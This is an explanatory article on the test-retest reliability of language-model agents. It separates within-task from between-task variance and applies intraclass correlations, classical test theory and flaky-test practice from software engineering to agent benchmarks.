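# Test-retest reliability of language-model agents, and how it differs from average accuracy

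## What does an average score leave out?

A language-model agent is a language model combined with software, called the scaffold, that turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or changing a customer's booking. The scaffold then feeds the result back so that the model can choose its next action. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and mostly report one number, the share of tasks that the agent completed. Test-retest reliability is a different property, the degree to which repeating a measurement under the same conditions gives the same results. For an agent, it is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task end the same way.

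### Tasks, runs and success probability

A task is one item of a benchmark, with a fixed instruction, starting state and grading rule. In SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, the instruction is a bug report, the starting state is the project's code before the bug was fixed, and the agent succeeds if the project's tests pass after its changes. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluator restores the starting state before the next run, so nothing carries over. The grade normally depends on what the agent did, not on what it claimed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

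An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so each agent has some probability, *p*, of succeeding on a given task in a single run. The same agent may have a *p* of 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that *p* depends on the agent as well as the task. Evaluators can't observe *p* directly, but if they run a task ten times and see seven successes, they can estimate it at 0.7. If they run the task only once and see a success, they learn only that *p* is not zero.

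Accuracy, which many papers write as pass@1, is the mean of *p* over all the tasks. Evaluators estimate it by the share of runs that succeed. One run of each task gives an estimate that is right on average, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers run each task only once. However, one run per task cannot show how *p* varies from task to task.

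### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six (*p* = 1) and always fails the other four (*p* = 0). Agent B has *p* = 0.6 on all ten. Both have an accuracy of 60%.

If each agent runs the same task twice, A's two results always agree. B's agree if both runs succeed, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or if both fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The total is 52%, barely above the 50% for two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 0.60 for A, which always succeeds on six tasks in ten, and 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for B.

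The difference between the two agents can be expressed in terms of variance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result of running a randomly chosen task varies both because the same task can come out differently on different runs and because some tasks are easier for the agent than others. The within-task variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task. A task contributes most to this average when *p* is 0.5 and nothing when *p* is 0 or 1. The between-task variance is the variance of *p* across tasks.

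A has *p* = 1 on six tasks and *p* = 0 on the other four, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero on every task and all of its variance, 0.24, is between tasks. B has *p* = 0.6 on every task, so all of its variance is within tasks, and it is also 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4).

The totals match for any two agents with the same accuracy. The within-task variance equals the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*², and the between-task variance equals the mean of *p*² minus the square of the mean. Add them and the *p*² terms cancel, which leaves:

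within-task variance + between-task variance = accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy therefore determines the total but not how it is split. For an agent with 60% accuracy, the total is 0.24, and any split is possible. Agent C in the table below, with *p* = 0.9 on five tasks and 0.3 on five, falls in between, as one would expect of most real agents.

| Agent | *p* on the ten tasks | Accuracy | Within-task variance | Between-task variance | Two runs agree | Five successes in a row |
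|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on six, 0 on four | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 100% | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 52% | 0.08 |
| C | 0.9 on five, 0.3 on five | 60% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 70% | 0.30 |

The agreement column depends only on the within-task variance. Two runs of a task with success probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the share of tasks on which two runs disagree is, on average, twice the within-task variance.

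Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also criticize accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because it does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. An agent can be consistent by their measure without performing well, so Agent A's four certain failures count as perfectly consistent.

Real agents can also have the same average accuracy but differ in how consistently they perform on each task. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents write the logic of computer games, tested the models GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 in three runs each. Both averaged 34.72%. GLM-5.2 solved 22.22% of the tasks in all three runs and Kimi-K3 only 15.28%, though Kimi-K3 solved slightly more tasks at least once (51.39% against 48.61%). GLM-5.2 therefore got the same result in all three runs, whether success or failure,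 on about 74% of tasks, and Kimi-K3 on about 64%. Three runs is a small sample, and more runs might narrow the gap.

With enough runs, an evaluator can measure how much of the variation in scores lies between tasks and how much lies between runs of the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 87 professional tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. (Some tasks award partial credit, so these are variances of scores, not just of passes and failures.) The between-task share, 78%, is the intraclass correlation, a measure psychologists use for repeated tests. The other 22% came from differences between runs of the same task.

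Breaking a score down by task type recovers some of the information lost in the average. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark of customer-management work, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) found two models tied at 64.32% in the first round of testing. GPT-4.1 Nano passed 81% of the retail tasks but only 32% of the customer-support tasks, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B's failures were spread more evenly across task types. But this breakdown comes from one run per task, so it can't show whether the models would fail the same tasks again.

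### Failures and successes that do not come back

The split matters to anyone repairing an agent. Developers usually fix a software fault by reproducing it, changing something, and checking that the fault is gone. This works for agent A because each of its four failing tasks fails on every run, so if one passes after a change, the change very probably fixed it.

With agent B, the method neither reliably reproduces a failure nor reliably confirms a repair. A failed task passes on the next run with probability 0.6, before anyone has touched the code. If the developer then makes a change that has no effect, the task will still pass three times in a row about 22% of the time, and the change will look like a successful repair. A real repair that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 can also look like a failure, because the next run still fails one time in ten. Anthropic describes this problem in teams without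 systematic tests, which wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand, fix it, and cannot tell a real regression from noise.

Rarer failures are even harder to reproduce. If the agent's chance of success on each run, *p*, is 0.95, ten reruns will all succeed about 60% of the time, and a developer could reasonably conclude that the user who complained had made a mistake.

A saved trajectory, the sequence of actions and observations in one run, preserves a failure even if it never recurs, but it does not show what to change. Bjarnason and colleagues print parts of two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B worked on the same task, adding a method to the web framework Django. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to zero. The two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single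 file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Someone who had only the failed run might conclude that the agent does not know where the method belongs, but the second run shows that it can find out. An instruction to search more widely might help, but one more run would not show whether it had.

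When an agent has a *p* of 0.6 on a task, the same within-task variance produces both successes and failures that may not repeat, though people tend to see it as a problem with failures. They look again at a failure, but usually put a success straight into a results table or a customer demonstration. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Claude Opus model also had a best score of 0.80, so anyone comparing only the best runs would have rated the two models equal on that task.

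Sediqin and colleagues checked whether agents that passed a task once would pass it again. They used public results from five agent configurations on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and compared the earliest run of each task with the other four. In 68 of the 180 cases where the agent passed the earliest run, it failed at least one of the others. On their professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

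The repeats also tended to score lower than the recorded run when it had passed and higher when it had failed. Chance would produce this pattern, because a run chosen because it passed is more likely than average to have been lucky. Across all tasks, the decreases and increases cancelled out almost completely. The mean change was at most 0.03 for every model, so the overall score showed almost none of this movement.

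### A stable total and stable tasks

Because of that cancellation, the benchmark total can stay about the same when the whole benchmark is run again, even if the agent's results on individual tasks change. People often assume that a stable total means the agent gets the same result on each task, so the two questions need to be kept separate.

If the runs are independent, the variance of the average score from one run of the benchmark to the next is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. For agent B, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points on ten tasks, which would make the instability obvious, but only 1.5 points on a thousand tasks of the same kind. The average looks more stable on the larger benchmark because gains and losses on individual tasks have more chances to offset each other. B is no more consistent, and two runs still disagree on 48% of the tasks.

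In an early example, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and ran it six times with GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task portion of SWE-bench. The scores, low by present standards, ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, or 52 to 56 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. Across the six runs, the agent solved 98 tasks (32.67%) at least once, so the best run missed 42 tasks that the agent solved in another run. The paper notes that average performance varied little, while results on individual tasks could change considerably.

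Figures from Yang and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of the within-task variance, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance of at least one success in two runs is *p*, for a success on the first, plus *p*(1 − *p*), for a failure followed by a success. So the within-task variance is the share of tasks solved at least once in two runs (23.89%) minus the accuracy (17.94%), or just under 0.06. Doubling it suggests that any two runs disagreed on about 12% of the tasks, or some 36 out of 300. Within-task variance made up about 40% of the total variance. At that level, the totals of independent runs should have varied by about 1.4 percentage points, but the six totals varied less, possibly by luck.

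Sometimes the gains and losses cancel exactly. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involve operating the parts of a web page, such as menus and date pickers. The model scored 52.5% both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks. Banerjee and colleagues saw Gemini 3.8 Flash pass 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds of the customer-management benchmark, although 15 tasks went from pass to fail and another 15 went from fail to pass.

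Small groups of tasks do not have this protection. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, two experimental conditions were identical until after the first attempt at each task, so any difference in first attempts had to be noise. With the model M2.7 at temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one condition and failed in the other. The benchmark divides its tasks among 50 projects, and 27 of those had different scores in the two conditions. One project went from 25% to 0% and another from 0% to 25%. A developer who cared about only one of these projects' web frameworks could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets of runs.

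When total scores barely change between runs, results on individual tasks may change a little or a lot. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, ran ten models on its tasks five times each. The standard deviation of the total scores averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 280 pairs of model and task, 231 had the same result in all five runs and 49 did not. These models were much more consistent on individual tasks than agent B, but the small spread of their total scores would not have been enough to show that.

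## What does test-retest reliability mean in psychology, and does it carry over to agents?

A pupil who scores 71 on an exam on Monday may score 66 on Friday without having forgotten anything, and a school that admits pupils after one sitting needs to know how much a score can vary by chance. Classical test theory grew out of psychologists' work on such problems. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace it to Charles Spearman's work in 1904 on how measurement error weakens correlations. Most of the theory applies to agents with little change. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from differences between tasks, needs more care because it depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent.

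### True scores and errors

The theory starts from one equation:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*X* is the score that a person gets, *T* is the person's true score and *E* is the error. Only *X* is observable, so *T* has to be defined. *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), a standard text by Lord and Novick, defines *T* as the average score that the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. This need not match the person's real ability. For example, a badly worded question that misleads a pupil every time lowers the pupil's true score and does not count as error. The errors average zero by definition, because *T* is the average of *X*.

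If an agent scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, its true score on a task is its probability of success, *p*. When *p* is 0.7, a success has an error of +0.3 and a failure has an error of −0.7. The expected error is zero because 70% of attempts are expected to succeed.

If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

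reliability = variance of *T* / variance of *X*

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far six patients can bend their lower spines. The observed values have a variance of 22.4 and the true values have a variance of 9.6, so the reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. More than half of the observed variance is due to measurement error.

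Nobody can observe true scores, but measuring each person twice is enough to estimate reliability. Each person's true score is the same both times and the errors are unrelated, so the two sets of scores vary together only because people's true scores differ. The correlation between the two sets equals the reliability, provided that the errors are equally large on both occasions.

A pupil who wants to know how far to trust a score of 71 needs the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the errors, because reliability has no units. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, gives the usual formula, *S*√(1 − *r*), where *S* is the standard deviation of the observed scores and *r* is the reliability. An exam with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91 has a standard error of 3 points. For repeated runs of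 an agent, the formula reduces to the square root of the within-task variance. That is 0.49 for agent B, which had *p* = 0.6 on every task, and zero for agent A, which always solved the same six tasks.

This is an average over tasks. The error on a single task is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task, so it is 0.5 on a task the agent solves half the time and 0.22 on one it solves 95% of the time.

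### What counts as a repetition

The definition of a true score refers to repetitions of the test, and psychologists can repeat a test in several ways. They can give people the same test again some weeks later, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is the test-retest coefficient. They can also write two versions with different questions of the same kind and difficulty, and give both on the same day. That correlation is the parallel-forms coefficient, and it reflects error from the choice of questions. If they give the two versions weeks apart, the correlation reflects error from both the choice of questions and the change of occasion. Lee and Harris stress that these coefficients are not interchangeable. Brennan goes further and says that a test has as many reliabilities as there are definitions of a repetition.

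Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies both ideas to language models. A retest gives the model the same prompt again, and a parallel form gives it a reworded prompt with the same meaning. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose it always succeeds when a customer asks it to "cancel" an order and always fails when asked to "call off" the order. Its retest reliability is perfect with either wording, but the result depends entirely on which word the customer uses. Lin cites a study by Oh and Demberg in which models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label on a scenario changed from "Case 1" to "(A)", which repeating only one version would not have revealed.

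Even a simple retest is hard to do well with people. They remember their earlier answers, improve with practice or get tired, and their ability may change between sittings. A retest also doubles the testing time. Lee and Harris note that researchers therefore use direct repetition less often than estimates from a single sitting, such as Cronbach's alpha. These estimates treat parts of one test as repetitions of each other, and they don't capture differences between days.

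Agents avoid most of these difficulties. Each run starts from a restored state, so practice and fatigue don't affect later attempts. Evaluators can also repeat a task far more often than any person would tolerate. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question.

The advantage disappears if something persists between runs. An agent may keep notes from earlier sessions, or the evaluator may restore the code but forget to restore the database. A later run could then succeed because an earlier one left the answer behind, and the runs would agree more often than independent attempts. A success rate that rises or falls with the order of the runs is a warning sign. A company may also change the model between test and retest, which breaks the assumption that the true score stays the same. Some products keep a memory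 on purpose, and resetting them removes the carryover between runs but tests the agent in a state its users never encounter.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Five people score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a test. A month later they take it again, and each scores exactly 10 points higher. The correlation between the two sittings is a perfect 1, although nobody got the same score twice. The shift doesn't matter if the test is only used to rank people, but with a pass mark of 65, two people pass the first time and four pass the second.

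Retest studies often make the mistake of using a correlation without checking agreement by an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found this in 18 of 29 retest studies with continuous scores.

The name "intraclass correlation" covers several formulas, however, and some of them also ignore a shift that affects everyone. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, show how much the choice matters with a small table in which four judges rate six subjects. The judges mostly agree on who is better than whom, but some of them mark much more harshly than others. From the same 24 ratings, Shrout and Fleiss get three values for the reliability of a single rating:

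- 0.71 if differences in harshness do not matter, because the same judges rate everyone
- 0.29 if they do matter, because the judges should be interchangeable
- 0.17 if the analysis treats each subject as having a separate set of judges, so that harshness is mixed in with all other error

McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, later extended the list to ten forms. Readers need to know which form a paper used to interpret a result such as "ICC = 0.7".

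### The one-way ICC for repeated runs

The form that gave 0.17 in that example is the one-way ICC, which Shrout and Fleiss write as ICC(1,1). It suits repeated runs of an agent. The model behind it splits each result into an overall mean, a difference that belongs to the task, and a remainder that belongs to the run. The ICC is then

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

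This is the same reliability formula, with tasks in place of people. It is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 1 for agent A, 0 for agent B, and 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38, for agent C, which has *p* = 0.9 on five tasks and 0.3 on the other five.

For retests, Koo and Li recommend a two-way model instead, which accounts separately for each testing session. This makes sense with people, because they all take the second session after the first and may all have improved. An agent's runs usually have no such order. The third run of one task has nothing in common with the third run of another, so there is no session effect to separate. There could be one, though, if an evaluator runs the whole benchmark on Monday and again on Friday. To check, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing the one-way ICC and both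 two-way versions. If the three nearly match, there was no systematic shift and the one-way value is safe to use.

Estimating the between-task variance takes some care. The obvious method is to average the runs of each task and take the variance of those averages, but the averages also differ by luck. Shrout and Fleiss remove the luck by subtraction. With *k* runs per task,

ICC = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (*k* − 1) × WMS)

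where WMS is the average variance within tasks and BMS is *k* times the variance of the task averages. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print for between-task variance leaves out the subtraction. For agent B, whose true ICC is 0, their version would give about 0.17 with five runs per task, because the lucky tasks look easy and the unlucky ones look hard. With 64 runs it would give less than 0.02, so the omission hardly affects most of their results. It matters more for the one model that they ran only eight times, and for anyone who copies the formula with a smaller budget.

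### How averaging raises reliability

A single run may be a poor guide to *p*, but the average of several runs is a better one. If the runs are independent, averaging *k* of them divides the within-task variance by *k* and leaves the between-task variance alone. The reliability of the average follows directly, and psychologists know it as the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of an average of *k* runs = *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

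Turned around, it gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − *R*))

To reach a target reliability of 0.9, an evaluator needs 0.9 × 0.25 / (0.75 × 0.1) = 3 runs of each task if the ICC is 0.75, and 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.1) = 21 runs if it is 0.3. The ICC is an estimate, and Shrout and Fleiss advise planning with the lower end of its confidence interval. If the estimate is 0.3 but the lower end is 0.2, the number of runs rises from 21 to 36.

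Psychology researchers also see reliability rise when they lengthen a test. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that, in a group of more than 250 people, reliability rose with the number of trials, and that some tasks needed more trials than others to become reliable.

An average of many ratings can be reliable even when a single rating is not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The researcher reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average over all 30 observers. She then drew conclusions about what a single observer would see, although the reliability of a single rating was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula). An evaluator would make the same mistake with an agent by running each task 21 times, reporting a reliability of 0.9 for the average, and letting readers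 think that the agent is consistent from run to run. The extra runs improve the estimate of *p*, but they don't make the single run a customer gets any more reliable.

### Tasks or agents as the things compared

A psychologist normally gives one test to many people and asks whether it separates them reliably. An evaluator of agents can compare either tasks or agents. Comparing tasks for one agent shows whether it succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time. Comparing agents on one benchmark shows whether the benchmark would rank them the same way again. Both results could be called "test-retest reliability", and one can be high while the other is low.

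Suppose five agents have success probabilities of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and each agent's probability is the same on all 1,000 tasks in a benchmark. Each agent's results on individual tasks are then as inconsistent between runs as its accuracy allows, and its ICC over tasks is 0. But with 1,000 tasks, each agent's total score barely changes between runs. The reliability of the total score for comparing agents is about 0.96, and the benchmark will almost always rank the five in nearly the same order.

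Even fairly steady agents can be ranked unreliably if their accuracies are nearly equal. For example, agents might have a within-task variance of 0.05 and an ICC over tasks of 0.75, but differ in accuracy with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone would give each agent's score a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The reliability of the ranking would be about 0.05, so the ranking from a second round would be almost unrelated to the first.

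Generalizability theory is psychology's method for dealing with several sources of variation together. Classical test theory puts everything that is not true score into a single error term, which generalizability theory separates into parts. According to Brennan, Lee Cronbach got funding in 1957 for a handbook of measurement and suggested spending the first few weeks on reliability, since it "has been studied thoroughly and is now understood". He and his colleagues never moved on to the other topics, and instead developed generalizability theory, publishing their book on it in 1972.

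Lee and Harris explain the method with a writing exam. A student's mark depends on how well the student writes, how hard the essay question is and how strict the marker is. It also depends on combinations of these factors, such as when a student happens to know a lot about the subject of one question. If every student answers every question and every marker reads every answer, the analysis can estimate the variance from each source. The examiner uses these estimates to decide whether adding a question or adding a marker would do more to make the marks reliable.

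For agents, the sources are the agent, the task, the combination of the two (one agent may be unusually bad at one task) and the run. The wording of the prompt can be another. Which of them count as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Things compared | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Does this agent get the same result on each task? | Tasks | Runs |
| Would these tasks rank the agents the same way again? | Agents | Runs |
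| Would new tasks of the same kind rank the agents the same way? | Agents | Runs, and agents' particular strengths and weaknesses |
| Is this agent's accuracy on such tasks above 80%? | One agent against a fixed mark | Runs, and the choice of tasks |

The last two rows differ in whether they concern relative or absolute error, a distinction Brennan makes. If a new set of tasks is harder for all agents by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but an agent may fall below the 80% mark.

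The choice also determines how much extra runs help. With one run on each of 100 tasks, the steady agent, which has a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.05, gets a score with a standard error of 2.2 points if we only want to know about those tasks, and 4.5 points if we treat them as a sample from a larger population. Ten runs per task reduce the first error to 0.7 points but the second only to 3.9, because most of the second comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and repeating the same tasks cannot remove that uncertainty.

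### The reliability paradox

The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low either because the measurement is noisy or because the things measured hardly differ. Psychologists know this weakness well, and Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found that it affects some of the best-established tasks in experimental psychology. They gave students seven such tasks in two sessions three weeks apart. One was the flanker task, in which a person reports which way an arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Conflicting arrows slow people down, and researchers measure the delay.

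In the first group of students, the delay had a standard error of 15 milliseconds, smaller than those of the two reaction times used to calculate it (24 and 32 milliseconds). Yet its ICC was only 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the reaction times. Subtracting one time from the other had removed much of the error, but also most of the difference between fast and slow people. In another task, people saw large letters made up of small ones. They noticed the large letter faster, and this effect was robust and about the same size in both sessions, but its ICC was 0.

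Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox because experimenters like an effect that is nearly the same in everyone, but that uniformity makes the ICC low. Redesigning the tasks can sometimes solve the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes new versions, including a flanker task, that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

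For an agent, a low ICC can mean that its results change from run to run, or that all the tasks are about equally hard for it. Suppose the within-task variance is 0.05, so that two runs disagree on 10% of tasks. If the between-task variance is 0.15, the ICC is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If the between-task variance is only 0.02, the ICC is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29. On the scale that Koo and Li suggest, 0.75 is the border of "good" reliability and 0.29 is "poor", even though two runs disagree on 10% of tasks in both cases.

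When each result is either a success or a failure, the total variance also determines the accuracy, except for whether it is above or below 50%. For agents that succeed more often than they fail, the ICC of 0.75 corresponds to about 72% accuracy and the ICC of 0.29 to about 92%. Replacing the first agent with the second would raise accuracy by 20 points without reducing consistency, yet it would lower the ICC by more than half. For an agent that never failed, both variances would be zero, so the ICC would be 0/0, which is undefined.

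Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC may come from tasks that differ too little. They still advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, and the example above shows why that rule fails. A higher ICC can also accompany more disagreement between runs. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning problems, they call GPT-5 more consistent than GPT-4o because its ICC was 0.63, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. But their accuracy figures imply that two runs of GPT-5 disagreed on about 18% of questions and two runs of GPT-4o on only about 9%, mainly because GPT-4o nearly always failed.

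The other suggestion, to use the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy, is sound because, at equal accuracy, a higher ICC can only come from lower within-task variance.

The ICC is also the right measure for telling things apart, the purpose psychologists designed it for. A researcher might want to know whether an agent fails more often on longer tasks. If the ICC is 0.3, the expected correlation between single-run results and task length, or any other fixed property of the tasks, is at most √0.3, or about 0.55, however strong the real relationship is. For this purpose, a low ICC is an obstacle whatever its cause, and the researcher needs more runs or more varied tasks.

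Anyone claiming that an agent is steady should report the within-task variance alongside the ICC. Hedge and colleagues do the equivalent by printing a standard error next to each ICC, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting both. Both numbers also depend on the tasks. If agent B is given ten more tasks that it always solves and ten that it never solves, its ICC rises from 0 to 0.68, and the share of tasks on which two runs disagree falls from 48% to 16%, even though it is as erratic as before on the original ten tasks. Comparing the consistency of two agents therefore requires running both on the same tasks.

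## How do software engineers handle tests that pass on one run and fail on the next?

Software engineers check their work with automated tests, short programs that run part of a product and compare the result with the expected one. They run these tests after every change, and a new failure should mean that the change broke something. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so its failure may not mean that anything broke. Engineers have several ways of dealing with flaky tests, and most of them are also useful for evaluating agents, but rerunning a failed test until it passes is risky in both fields.

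### How unchanged code gives two verdicts

Suppose a shop's software tracks the number of apples in stock. In the tests below, `start` starts a sale in the background, and the test continues without waiting for it to finish.

```
stock = {}                  # both tests use this

test_restock:
    stock["apples"] = 10

test_two_sales:
    start(sell_one_apple)
    start(sell_one_apple)
    sleep(2 seconds)
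    check that stock["apples"] is 8
```

`test_two_sales` passes if `test_restock` runs first and both sales finish within two seconds. On a busy machine, a sale may take longer, and the test then fails because it checks the count too early, which is a timing fault.

The two sales also run at the same time, which makes a concurrency fault possible. Each sale reads the count, subtracts one and writes the result back. If both read 10 before either writes, both write 9, and the check fails however long the test waits.

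Test order matters as well. `test_two_sales` relies on `test_restock` to put ten apples in stock, so it fails if it happens to run first.

The timing and order faults are mistakes in the tests, but the concurrency fault is in the shop's software, which would fail to record a sale whenever two customers bought apples at the same time.

### What makes tests flaky

The best-known study of what causes flaky tests is *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), by Luo, Hariri and colleagues. They searched the records of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts more than 150 open-source projects, for code changes whose descriptions contained "intermit" or "flak". Of the 1,129 changes they found, 486 seemed to fix a distinct flaky test. They examined 201 of these closely, from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161.

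In 74 of the 161 cases, the test did not wait properly for something running in the background. Another 32 were concurrency faults, and 19 depended on the order in which the tests ran. Together, these three causes accounted for more than three-quarters of the sample. Rarer causes included clocks, random numbers and unreliable networks; one test failed only when a randomly generated byte was zero.

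A typical timing fault occurred in a test for the database HBase. The test started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer than that to start. The developers replaced the fixed wait with a command that waits for the server to respond, for up to three minutes.

Most of the tests (126) had been flaky from the start, and fixing a flaky test took more than a year on average. The sample only includes tests that developers managed to fix and described with one of two keywords, so it probably underrepresents causes that are hard to find.

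Assigning one cause to each test may also be too simple. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examined reports of fixed flakiness problems in SAP HANA, a commercial database, and concluded that a flaky test can belong to several categories. The apple test belongs to three, so an engineer who lengthened the sleep would make it fail less often but might then stop looking for the other causes.

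### How common they are

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so about 15 could be expected to fail because of flakiness alone, and all of them had to pass before a release. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Developers got used to false alarms and often ignored real failures too.

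Other figures from Google look much lower. In data that Luo and colleagues obtained from the company, flaky tests accounted for only 4.56% of test failures. The difference probably arises because a truly broken test fails on every run until someone repairs it, which adds many failures to the total but only one change from pass to fail. A later Google post counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a given week, less than 2% of the company's tests. A test that gives a flaky result once every few months would rarely show up in a single week, though it could still be among the 16%. The share of tests that look flaky therefore depends on how long engineers watch them, just as the share of tasks on which an agent gets mixed results depends on how many times it runs each one.

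The same post found that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky. Most agent tasks would count as very large tests, since one run may involve a whole operating system or website and dozens of steps.

### Rerunning and estimating a rate

Engineers usually start by rerunning the failed test on the same code. If it passes, it is flaky. If it keeps failing, it may be broken or may just pass rarely, and ruling out a rare pass takes many reruns. Luo and colleagues report that Google at the time reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, cites earlier research in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, while the cost of reruns was negligible by comparison.

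A label treats a test that fails once in a thousand runs the same as one that fails every other time. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a score that the company, now called Meta, introduced in 2018 to measure how flaky each test is. The model behind the score gives every test two unknown probabilities:

- *b* is the probability that something is really broken, either in the code or in a service that the test depends on. The test then fails however often it is rerun.
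- *f* is the probability that the test fails although nothing is broken. This is the flakiness score.

In the simplest version, the system retries each failed test once, and there are three possible results:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Passes first time | (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − *b*) × *f* × (1 − *f*) |
| Fails twice | *b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*² |

Dividing the second probability by the first gives *f*. Suppose a test passes on the first run 900 times, fails and then passes 90 times, and fails twice 110 times. Then *f* is about 90/900, or 0.1. At that rate, flakiness would account for about 10 of the double failures. The other 100 came from something really broken, so *b* is about 100/1,100, or 9%.

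Facebook uses Bayesian inference to estimate both numbers, which also shows how uncertain the estimates are. The method needs no extra runs because it uses results from tests that engineers run anyway. A steady test that fails for a whole week because a setting is wrong correctly gets a score near zero.

Facebook's engineers first looked for tests that were never flaky, but found that every test of a whole system was flaky to some degree. They concluded that it is more useful to ask how flaky a test is. In *From Start-ups to Scale-ups*, Harman and O'Hearn (2018) also argue that engineers should assume all tests are flaky, and call for better ways to assess how flaky each one is. On this view, a single failure is stronger or weaker evidence of a fault depending on how often the test usually fails, and engineers can spend their repair time on the flakiest tests instead of trying to eliminate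 flakiness altogether.

Engineers can also use this approach to decide when to stop rewriting a test. Facebook compares a test's score with that of the simplest possible test written with the same tools. If the two are about equal, rewriting the test won't help, because the remaining failures come from the tools. The simplest test's score was well below 1% for tests of small pieces of code but reached 10% for some tools that test a whole system.

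### Quarantining and fixing

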